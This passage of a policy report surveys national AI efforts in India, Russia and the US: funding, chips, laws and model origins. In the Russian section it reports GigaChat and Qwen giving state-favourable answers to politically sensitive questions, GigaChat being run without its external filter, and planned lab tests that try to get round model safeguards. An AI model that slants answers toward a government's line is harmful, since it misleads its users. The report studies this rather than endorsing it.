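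Part of this problem can be measured in tokens, the pieces into which a program called a tokeniser splits text before a model processes it. If the tokeniser was trained on little Odia text, it cuts each Odia word into many small pieces. If one model's tokeniser needs two tokens for an average word and another's needs six, the second model will be slower and cost three times as much for the same text at the same price per token. Sarvam AI built its tokeniser for all 22 languages and reports the biggest savings for smaller ones such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

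Speech matters too, because many Indians are not comfortable reading or writing. A farmer who phones a government service in Maithili, for example, needs accurate speech recognition more than advanced mathematical reasoning. Bhashini, the government's translation platform, offers more than 350 models for speech and translation. Sarvam is working with the agency that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system.

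One objection is that foreign models already do much of this, and BharatGen's own results support it. On Sanskriti, the test of Indian culture, two small foreign models beat Param2 by eight points or more, and gpt-oss-20b almost matched Param2 in the ten-language quiz. Foreign developers also train on Indian text. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test of how often models make things up in Indian languages, describes Alibaba's Qwen3 as trained on many languages, including Indian ones. Indians make up a large share of ChatGPT and Claude users.

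The case for Indian models is therefore strongest in areas where foreign companies have little reason to make an effort, such as small languages, cheap phone services and software that has to run inside a government building. It is weaker for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and is an attractive market for any company. A separate argument is independence, but a ministry with its own copy of any open-weight model, including Qwen or gpt-oss, can keep using it whatever the US government decides, so India needs teams like Sarvam's only to be able to train the next model.

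### Reliance, Adani, Tata and the others

India's biggest companies could afford much more computing power than the Mission, but they have mostly chosen to house and sell other people's AI.

| Company | Announced | Firmer plans | Part in training models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | ₹10 trillion ($110 billion) over seven years | Data centres under construction in Jamnagar; ₹855 crore joint venture with Meta | Mainly sells services based on partners' models |
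| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | Data-centre partner for Google in Visakhapatnam | Supplies buildings and power |
| Tata | Up to 1 gigawatt of capacity for OpenAI | First 100 megawatts for OpenAI; up to ₹18,000 crore with the investor TPG | Mainly supplies data centres and IT services |
| Tech Mahindra | – | One of the Mission's twelve teams | Trains small models for Hindi and education |
| Krutrim | ₹10,000 crore | ₹2,000 crore | Has released models of its own |

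Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, announced the ₹10 trillion at the Delhi summit. It is almost a hundred times the Mission's outlay, but Reliance intends to spend it over seven years and could change its plans. The company also expected to open more than 120 megawatts of capacity in Jamnagar, in western India, in the second half of 2026. If used entirely for AI chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, that capacity could power around 85,000 of them, more than twice the number in the Mission's pool.

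Reliance has turned to American partners for models. Its joint venture with Meta, in which it holds 70%, offers businesses tools based on Llama, and in October 2025 it began giving customers of its mobile network 18 months of free access to Google's Gemini. The free offer is probably good business for Reliance, but it makes it harder for Indian start-ups to charge those customers for a chatbot.

Adani's $100 billion is for data centres powered by renewable energy. The most concrete part of its AI business depends on Google, which plans to spend about $15 billion on a site in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with Adani's data-centre company as a partner. Tata Consultancy Services, the Tata group's IT company, has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, the first customer of its new data-centre business. Tata and TPG plan to provide their ₹18,000 crore in equity and debt over several years.

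American companies have also promised large sums. PIB lists ₹1.5 trillion from Microsoft, ₹2.9 trillion from Amazon and ₹1.25 trillion from Google, together 54 times the Mission's outlay, though not all of it is for AI. PIB expects India's data-centre capacity to grow from 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030, and the Takshashila Institution thinks new tax cuts for data centres will increase demand for the centres more than the Mission's subsidies will. India will have far more AI chips as a result, but the chips' owners and their customers will decide what to train on them.

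Tech Mahindra, whose former head took up Altman's challenge in 2023, trains its own small models. At the summit it presented a Hindi model for education with 8 billion parameters, built with Nvidia's software. Another IT company, HCLTech, invested $150 million in the model developer Sarvam in June 2026 and will develop models with it for clients around the world, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026).

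Krutrim began with more ambition than any of them. Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the taxi company Ola, started it in 2023, and investors valued it at $1 billion a few months later. In February 2025 he announced an investment of ₹2,000 crore and promised ₹10,000 crore by the following year, about as much as the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. He also released Krutrim-2, a model with 12 billion parameters based on the design of a Mistral model. The company cut staff several times later that year. It is not among the Mission's twelve teams.

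Outside investors do not seem to have supplied the promised ₹10,000 crore. Das (2026) reports in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* that start-ups working on AI for Indian languages raised $399 million in 2026, of which Sarvam took $345 million. All the others shared $54 million, about a twentieth of what Aggarwal promised. He could still use his own fortune or borrow, but a speech is not enough evidence that he will invest that much.

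### Is anyone in India building a frontier model?

The government's stated priority is the use of AI across farming, health care, schools and public services, which PIB calls an "AI diffusion" strategy. At Davos in January 2026, Vaishnaw said that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95% of the work. The Takshashila Institution found the same outlook in the 2026 budget speech, where all 11 mentions of AI concern practical uses. The strategy is close to the late-mover approach that NITI Aayog recommended in 2018.

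Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, argued in 2024 that India should leave giant models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on small models and useful applications. This is sensible for a government that spends less than ₹1,000 crore a year on AI. Training a frontier model would use up the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget, and the model would be out of date within a year or two.

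At Sarvam's developer conference in July 2026, Kumar said that the company was training a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that it is meant to compete with frontier systems in programming, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Kumar expected it within six months, which would mean by the end of January 2027.

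Sarvam can afford the model itself. Suppose it has 40 billion active parameters and Sarvam trains it on 20 trillion tokens. This would take 4.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 4.4 million H100-hours, and cost around $9 million at $2 an hour. The research compute, including experiments, might cost between $40 million and $90 million at the ratios given earlier for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. That is well within the $345 million Sarvam raised in 2026.

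However, such a run would be only about 1.5 times the size of V3's and 1% of the size of Grok 4's. It could produce a strong model by the standards of early 2025, and a better one if Sarvam's methods are good, but these figures give no reason to expect a rival to the best models of 2027. Wu Dao 2.0 had already shown in 2021 that a trillion parameters is a poor guide to a model's quality. To compete seriously, Sarvam would need something like the $23 billion that DeepSeek raised in 2026, nearly 70 times what Sarvam raised that year.

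Sarvam would also have to earn money, and it is moving towards the large firms' business. It now rents out access to other developers' open-weight models on chips it obtained without government help. Critics complained that this strays from its purpose. Kumar replied that many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country and want faster responses than a distant data centre can give. In November the company hired the former head of Google Cloud in India as its president. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) calls turning research into a lasting global business the company's biggest test. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes local adaptation and hosting as part of what Sarvam sells.

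This money could support years of steady work on Indian models, but it would not cover training a frontier model, which neither the government nor any large Indian company has offered to fund.

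## Russia from 2024 to 2026: a state bank, a search company and Chinese base models

In November 2025 Sber, Russia's state-controlled bank, released an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the largest model from India's Sarvam. Sber says it trained the model from scratch. Most other Russian developers, including the search company Yandex, start from models that Alibaba gives away. The government wants domestic AI in ministries, hospitals and schools, and in July 2026 President Putin signed a law defining which models count as domestic.

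### Targets for 2030

In February 2024 Putin revised the 2019 strategy, adding figures that the first version lacked. The main target is for AI to add 11.2 trillion roubles (about $136 billion) to Russia's GDP by 2030, a 56-fold increase from 0.2 trillion in 2022. This requires growth of 65% a year for eight years if both figures are yearly amounts, but less if the larger one is a running total.

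Officials will have to estimate AI's contribution because nobody can observe it directly. If Sber uses a model to decide who gets a loan and its profits rise, an economist has to estimate what the bank would have earned with its older software.

Putin told a conference in December 2024 that Russia must become a world leader both in creating AI and in spreading it through every area of life, according to RFE/RL (2025). A year later he asked for a national plan to introduce generative AI across the economy. In February 2026 he set up a presidential commission on AI, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). The new commission reports to the president, whereas CSET said in 2019 that it was unclear to whom the government's earlier AI commission reported.

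### What Russian law calls a sovereign model

The first draft of the AI law, published in March 2026, tried to cover the whole field, including individual rights and liability. Lawyers and companies attacked it. Rosneft, the country's largest oil company, doubted that "sovereign" models were feasible, according to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026). In June, legislators replaced the draft with a narrower bill on large foundation models, according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026). Putin signed it on July 26.

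Under the law, a large foundation model has at least 1 billion parameters, suits many different tasks, serves as a basis for other software and performs intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above a person's. Lawyers apply this definition to existing models, although the last condition sounds like AGI. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples.

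The law then creates two privileged categories, sovereign and national. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a guide by another law firm, Pepeliaev Group, sets out the conditions.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the developer | The Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, holding over 50% of votes | The same |
| Where the model answers users and stores data | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
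| Official check | Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| Development | The Russian developer does the work at every stage and can repeat all of it, including training | The Russian developer sets and changes the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | See below | Allowed under an open-source licence |

The requirement to repeat the training matters most. A company that starts from Qwen cannot meet it, because Alibaba publishes the model's parameters but not the data used to train them. Goncharuk's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026), published in the government's newspaper, describes a stricter rule under which sovereign models may contain only domestic components. If regulators applied that literally, perhaps no model would qualify, since almost every developer trains with PyTorch, a software library that began at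 Meta. Neither law firm mentions a requirement to use Russian chips.

The low threshold of 1 billion parameters also makes sovereign status easier to get than the name suggests. In 2025 Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Lite, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch. A model of that size might qualify even if the company's best product did not. Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027, according to Profile's *Шадаев: весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (2026), though registration will show only who controls the models and not how good they are.

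The law contains no budget for training. It mainly helps developers by protecting their market, because the government can require its own information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign or national models. Developers of these models also get access to state data and may train on any work they obtained lawfully or that is freely available. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) adds that the rules for the two categories start in March 2027 and that existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia. Most ministries will therefore have little reason to switch soon.

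Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, thinks the law will protect a monopoly of Sber and Yandex. She has competitors' interests to defend, but she is probably right. Few other companies can pay for a large model, and the ownership rule keeps out foreign investors who might have financed one.

### Testing a model's values

The government has not yet decided how to check a model's values. Kuteynikov and Popovets cite a report in the newspaper Vedomosti that the ministry is drafting the procedure with the FSB (the domestic security service) and the agency for technical security. Under the proposal, developers would disclose the model's design and filters. Accredited laboratories would then question the model and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision.

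The questions would come from a test based on a presidential decree that lists the values. According to CNews's *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026), Yandex has offered the government a design for such a test, so the company may help write the test even though its own models need approval.

On December 2, 2026, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told political consultants that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. He estimated that over half of Russia's AI users depend on models from abroad (Meduza, *Ethics abroad, control at home*, 2026).

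Sber can also censor GigaChat with a filter outside the model. The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* describes a separate model that Sber used to screen GigaChat's conversations, so strictly that the chatbot was "simply unusable". Anyone who downloads the open weights can run GigaChat without that filter. A LessWrong user, iva, did so with the 702-billion-parameter model in *iva's shortform* and asked it 21 questions on sensitive Russian subjects, such as who started the war in Ukraine. In Russian, it refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to three more. Qwen gave answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party on 19 of 21 questions about China. The test was quick, and another AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and graded the answers, but the results suggest that GigaChat's own training had made it less political than Sber's chatbot. The new values test could change that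 if laboratories examine the model without its filters.

### GigaChat

*GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev, Leleytner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier generation of Sber's models, which also used a mixture-of-experts design. Clark (2025), in the American newsletter *Import AI 417*, called these models "not very good". The open-weight version solved 38% of the tasks in HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, and scored significantly worse than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

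Sber's closed models scored about 87% on HumanEval, which Clark found suspiciously high. Good closed models from other companies were scoring at that level in 2025, which makes the score less suspicious. But HumanEval's questions had been public since 2021, so any developer might have trained on them by accident. Sber's best model came sixth on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests that the Russian AI industry supports.

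In November 2025, Sber released much more ambitious models. GigaChat Ultra Preview has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token, and can handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The smaller GigaChat Lightning has 10 billion parameters, of which 1.8 billion are active. Sber allows commercial use of both.

Ultra Preview is almost the same size as DeepSeek's V3, which came out eleven months earlier, and Sber's engineers say they modelled its design on DeepSeek's. They could do this and still train the model from scratch, because a design determines how the parameters work together and training sets their values. The Moscow Times (2025) describes an earlier Sber model, GigaChat MAX, as based on DeepSeek's code.

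If Sber used as much text as DeepSeek did for V3 and trained as efficiently, the run would take about 2.6 million hours on H800 chips, or 54 days on 2,000 of them. Sber can easily pay for this from its profits, and a cluster of that size is plausible in Russia even under sanctions. Repeating DeepSeek's run is an achievement, and it has given Russia a team that can do all the work itself. But Sber had DeepSeek's published report to follow, and the run would be less than 1% the size of the one for Grok 4.

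Ultra Preview's performance is harder to judge. Sber advertised it as better than DeepSeek V3.1 on specialised tests, but a company that chooses the tests can usually find some that favour its product. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, tried GigaChat in 2026 and found that it failed at rather basic tasks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). A few failures are also too little evidence to judge a model's overall performance.

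Sber's current top model is GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. 虎嗅网's *俄罗斯AI生态悄然演进* (2026) reports that Sber cut the model's parameter count substantially and made it generate long texts four times as fast. Its attention mechanism now resembles Qwen's. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, argues that customers want a concrete problem solved at a clear price and do not care about parameter counts. He is right about most customers, but the argument also suits a company that cannot buy enough chips to train a larger model.

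### Where the other Russian models come from

Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all of them except GigaChat are built on Alibaba's Qwen.

| Developer | Model | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat | None; design modelled on DeepSeek's | Sber's own description |
| Yandex | YandexGPT 5 Pro | Qwen2.5-32B | Yandex's documentation |
| Yandex | Alice AI | Qwen3-235B | Yandex's documentation |
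| T-Bank | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | T-Bank's model page; Novaya Gazeta's test |
| MTS, a phone operator | Cotype | Qwen2.5-32B | MTS's article; Novaya Gazeta's test |
| Wildberries, an online shop | BerryLM | A Qwen model | Novaya Gazeta's test |

When the weights are open, a tester can check such a claim reliably by comparing the number of layers, the tokeniser's vocabulary and the parameters themselves, because two companies that train separately will not end up with the same billions of parameters. With a closed chatbot, a tester has to look for clues in the answers. Asking the chatbot who made it is a poor method, because a model trained on another chatbot's text may name the wrong company. In its account of the finding, bne IntelliNews does not say which method the newspaper used.

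This hardly matters for most of the models, because their developers have published the same information. Yandex wrote that it started its training with the weights of Qwen2.5-32B rather than "random weights". The claim about BerryLM is weaker because it depends on the newspaper's test alone.

In July 2026 German Gref, the head of Sber, accused Yandex of merely fine-tuning Qwen, and Yandex denied it, according to Respublica, a site critical of the Kremlin. Both positions are defensible. Fine-tuning usually means a short round of training on chosen examples, whereas Yandex says it ran a full training cycle after copying the weights, which can change a model a great deal, especially in how well it writes Russian. But Yandex still started from a model that Alibaba had paid to train. Gref also had a commercial reason to raise the subject, because a law enacted about three weeks later reserves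 sovereign status for developers like Sber.

Yandex says starting from Qwen3-235B took an order of magnitude less time than starting from random weights. Alibaba trained that model, which has 22 billion active parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. By the scaling rule, this took 4.8 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 4.4 million H100-hours at 30% of top speed. That is three months on 2,000 chips, while a run a tenth as long would take nine days. Yandex could afford the roughly $9 million that the longer run would cost, but the chips would be unavailable for other work during those three months. Yandex would also have to repeat many of the experiments Alibaba used to learn how to train such a model.

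Yandex therefore made a reasonable choice for its customers, and it has got better results in Russian than the base model gave. In late 2024 Sber's engineers called Qwen nearly unusable in Russian. According to 虎嗅网, Yandex's internal tests put YandexGPT 5.1 Pro level with leading commercial models on more than 60% of a set of Russian tasks. However, Kuteynikov and Popovets found the models from Yandex, T-Bank and MTS well outside the top ten, even on Russian-language leaderboards. A team at ITMO University in St Petersburg reported in November that Russian models had secured a place among the best for local tasks, according to Computerra's *Российские LLM закрепились в топе локальных задач* (2026), but "local tasks" is a broad enough term that the result could depend on which tasks were chosen.

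Customers increasingly use Chinese models directly. On Yandex's cloud platform, Yandex's models handled 54% of the text in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5%. Qwen and DeepSeek together handled almost 35%, and part of Yandex's 54% came from models built on Qwen. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) attributes the demand to lower prices and easier payment.

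### Chips, electricity and people

The United States and its allies have blocked sales of advanced AI chips to Russia since 2022. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that Russian models now run on Chinese accelerators and on Western chips that companies bought before the controls or smuggled through third countries. Russia's own Baikal accelerators should arrive around 2029 or 2030. UNITED24 Media reports in *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values* that Gref has been looking for Chinese chips, and that Chinese manufacturers serve Chinese customers first. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet and has an interest in stressing Russian weakness, but Huawei's inability to meet demand in China supports its account of the shortage.

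Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that smuggling into Russia fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Even 100 servers with eight chips each would hold only 800 chips, the number that Yandex used to train YaLM 100B in 2022. Smuggling fell partly because Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from delays in network traffic and block the chip. Renting chips abroad is also getting harder, because the US rule of November 2026 covers Russian as well as Chinese customers.

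According to bne IntelliNews, all Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned capital expenditure of at least $635 billion for 2026. Smuggled B300 servers sell for about $2.8 million each in China. At that price, $2 billion would buy around 700 servers, containing 5,600 chips.

This budget is hard to reconcile with imports of a few dozen servers, which would cost less than $300 million. Russian companies may be spending the rest on Chinese hardware or failing to spend it, or the estimate of smuggled servers may be too low. That estimate is somewhat uncertain because smuggling is hard to measure.

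New chips would also need electricity. All of Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while a single American campus near Memphis already draws 1.3 gigawatts. Around Moscow, where most of Russia's AI developers are, utilities refuse to connect new data centres because they have no spare capacity. A law that came into force in March 2026 sets uniform rules for data centres and puts them on a state register, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, but ending the shortage will require new power lines and power stations.

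It is hard to measure how many specialists Russia has lost. RFE/RL describes an exodus, and one of The Bell's sources knew several important members of Yandex's language-model team who had left the country, some of them for OpenAI. Another source said that a skilled person could live very well in Russia but would earn more and do more satisfying work in the West. Only a few people in any country have led a large training run, so losing even a handful of them can set a company back.

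Yandex also lost its founder and its international business. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian operations to government-approved investors in 2024. The international business became Nebius, an Amsterdam company led by the founder, Arkady Volozh, that rents out AI computing power. Nebius can buy the Nvidia chips that Yandex's Russian business now needs, and in 2025 it signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that a company based in Russia could never have won this contract, because sanctions alone would have prevented it and no global company wants to give Russian agencies access to its clients' data.

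### Sovereign AI for export

Sber offers its models to other governments as a way to depend less on American technology. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Russian companies presented what AI Alliance's *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026) calls a "full-fledged national AI technology stack", from language models to humanoid robots. The AI Alliance is an industry group whose supervisory board Vedyakhin chairs. Another AI Alliance announcement (2026) promotes "sovereign Russian large language models" and describes T-Bank's T-Pro 2.1, part of a line built on Qwen. Under the new law, that model could at best qualify as national rather than sovereign.

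The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that Russian AI may appeal to authoritarian governments because Moscow can promise them more control over what a model tells their citizens and less reliance on Western companies. A government could also get that control by training an open-weight Chinese model on its own examples, and would probably be starting with a better model than Russia's. Sber's real advantages are that it can send engineers, has experience installing AI in state offices, and works in Russian, which many officials in Central Asia speak.

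By Russia's own definition, though, no customer can buy a sovereign model, because a government that installs GigaChat has not trained it and could not repeat the training. That government would depend on a Russian state bank instead of an American company, and the bank itself needs foreign chips. Open weights reduce this dependence, but Qwen and DeepSeek models have them too.

A report from the Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion forum close to the Kremlin, proposes that Russian developers help Chinese AI products enter the markets of other former Soviet countries, according to Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026). The report also recommends learning from China how to run models on mixed hardware. This humbler role suits Russian companies' strengths better than competing with Alibaba for the same customers.

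### Is Russia one of three AI powers?

Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's committee on information policy, said while presenting the AI law that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the race. Profile's article on Shadaev's remarks mentions a lag of six to eight months. That figure is very optimistic if it means the lag behind the world's best models, because Sber needed eleven months to release a model of V3's size, and V3 was not the best model in the world when it came out.

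Russian AI products have many users. Yandex's browser, which includes the Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users and is among the ten most used AI products on phones, according to a ranking by the American investment firm a16z cited by Huxiu (虎嗅网). That is a large number for a country of Russia's size, although some of these people surely use the product only as a browser. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, says Russia's AI market was worth $6.3 billion in 2025 despite the sanctions and may reach $47.5 billion by 2034. But a market estimate includes money spent on running Chinese models, so it is a poor measure of Russia's ability to train its own.

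Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, is more pessimistic than the politicians. He warned in September 2026 that Russia could fall "catastrophically" behind even though it has people who know how to build AI, according to The Moscow Times. Yandex wants state help, which gives it a motive for such warnings, but the shortages of chips and power support his view.

Kiselev calls GigaChat and similar projects niche products for the Russian market, particularly for state customers. He blames Russia's institutions more than the sanctions. He argues that entrepreneurs will not build great companies where courts cannot protect their property, and that countries where a small circle holds all the power are bound to stagnate technologically.

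His description of GigaChat is accurate, but the general rule is too broad. China's courts are not independent of the Communist Party either, yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all trained models close to the frontier. China had a much larger home market and more engineers than Russia. Unlike Russia, it also had legal access to good Nvidia chips until 2023 and several owners willing to risk billions.

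Private funding for large AI models depends on property rights. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, could spend heavily on chips because he expected to keep his company. In Russia, the founder of the bank that became T-Bank said the Kremlin had forced him to sell his stake, and Yandex was sold to approved buyers two years later. Anyone rich enough to finance a company like DeepSeek in Russia has seen both cases, which leaves Sber as the only Russian developer that trains very large models from scratch.

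## The United States in 2025 and 2026: private labs and the government's part

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.34 billion, a record for an initial public offering (IPO), according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The previous record was $75 billion, set in June by SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Anthropic's sale raised about three and a half times as much as DeepSeek's two funding rounds and ten times the capital of China's national AI fund.

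The US government provides very little of the funding for the leading American models. It helps with permits, land, contracts and publicity. In 2026 it barred Anthropic from military systems after the company refused its terms.

### Borrowing to build data centres

Rhodium Group estimates that investment in American data centres will reach about $800 billion in 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle used to pay for most of their construction from earnings but now borrow heavily.

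| Five companies combined | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | $191 billion | $14 billion |
| Net cash raised from debt | $90 billion | $163 billion |

If the companies keep up this pace, they will borrow $326 billion in 2026, 3.6 times as much as in 2025. Most of the new debt is long-term bonds. At 4.4% interest, $163 billion of debt costs about $7 billion a year, which companies of this size can afford. The greater risk is that AI chips go out of date within several years, while many of the bonds run longer. If customers buy less computing power than expected, the companies will still owe the money. Rhodium therefore considers the bond market, along with loans from private investment funds, central to whether the boom can last.

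### OpenAI flat, Anthropic growing

The cloud companies' income depends partly on the labs that rent their chips. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures and partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

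OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at this rate. But investors have become harder to persuade. In September the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a lower valuation.

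Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Xinhua also reports a net loss of $104 billion for the same period, but this is probably less serious than it looks. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter was more than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. If both reports are right, at least $90 billion of Anthropic's net loss came from outside its operations. The most likely cause is an accounting rule. A company that has issued securities that convert into shares may have to record a loss as they become more valuable, although no cash leaves the company.

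Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the company sold only about 5% of itself. DeepSeek sold around 17% in its second round to raise a fifth as much. If Anthropic spent all $81 billion on research compute and used a tenth of it for final training runs, it would have about $8 billion for those runs, near the top of the range that Bengio and colleagues expected one next-generation run to cost.

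The US system shares a weakness with China's, in that most of the money depends on investor sentiment. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, although a Senate hearing with Jensen Huang the day before had also hurt them.

### Public money and public endorsement

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump hosted the White House announcement of Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. None of the money was federal. The first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi and the only one of the four linked to a state. Trump promised to use emergency powers to help with electricity, but construction at the first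 site, in Abilene, Texas, had already begun in 2024.

The AI Action Plan, written by Trump's advisers, followed on July 23, 2025. It recommended more than 90 steps to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and spread American AI abroad. Like the Chinese strategies, it had no total budget. Trump signed an order the same day to speed up federal permits for large data centres and open federal land to them. The Energy Department offered private companies four of its own sites to build on, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

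A permit may be more useful than a grant to a company that has plenty of money but no site with power for its chips. Most data centres, however, are on private land and need approval from local officials and a connection from a utility, neither of which the federal government can simply order.

These are the main measures, with the sums announced when they began.

| Measure | Public money | Other help |
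|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | None | A White House launch; a promise of help with electricity |
| Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, mid-2025 | Up to $200 million each | The Pentagon as a prominent customer |
| Permits and federal sites, July 2025 | Little directly | Faster reviews; land |
| Stake in the chipmaker Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion for about 10% | A sign that the government wants Intel to survive |
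| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | About $320 million in first investments | Scientific data and supercomputers |

The sums add up to about $10 billion, or 1.3% of one year's data-centre investment. Nearly all of it went to Intel, which makes chips and does not train frontier models. The four labs could earn at most $800 million from the Pentagon contracts, a thousandth of that investment. The full federal contribution is larger, because the table leaves out classified work, ordinary research grants and later contracts. But it would have to be many times larger to be substantial compared with data-centre investment.

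Most of the money the government put into Intel came from grants it had already awarded the company under the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law to subsidise chip factories. Trump's officials turned the grants into shares without taking a seat on the board. In December 2025 the government also agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip-making machines.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and Google followed with a price of 47 cents. The companies were selling at a loss, presumably in the hope of larger contracts later.

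A tax law of July 2025 is probably worth more to the industry than most of these programmes. It lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 at once. Spread over five equal yearly deductions, starting now, the same saving would be worth $19.10 at 5% interest. The benefit amounts to a discount of about 2%. If half of this year's $800 billion goes on equipment that qualifies, the discount is worth almost $8 billion. Companies outside AI get the same deduction, so this is public money but not an AI policy.

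### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national programme for building AI. Trump set it up by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect the supercomputers and research data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform. Scientists in fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and biotechnology would use the platform to train models for their fields and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

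In December 2025 the Energy Department signed cooperation agreements for Genesis with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The companies provide general-purpose models, and the government provides scientific data that they cannot easily get. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading, because the government owned and directed that effort in the 1940s.

The government's computers are large by the standards of public research. In October 2025, Nvidia and Oracle agreed to help build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2. That is more than the IndiaAI Mission's entire pool but not enough to overtake the private labs, especially since many groups of scientists will share it.

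### The Action Plan and China's Five-Year Plan

Martin Chorzempa argues in the DigiChina forum that the Action Plan has striking similarities to China's 15th Five-Year Plan. Both governments see AI as crucial to international competition and want to speed up its development and use. Both also favour open models despite the safety risks. American officials want "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Chinese planners write about storming heavily fortified positions.

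Chorzempa sees the role of the state as the biggest difference between the American and Chinese plans. The American plan is mostly meant to remove obstacles, such as regulations that slow companies down. The Chinese plan gives the state a more active part in developing chips, computing networks and a market for data, so that China depends less on the United States.

The American government practises more industrial policy than its plan suggests. It owns part of Intel, and it agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

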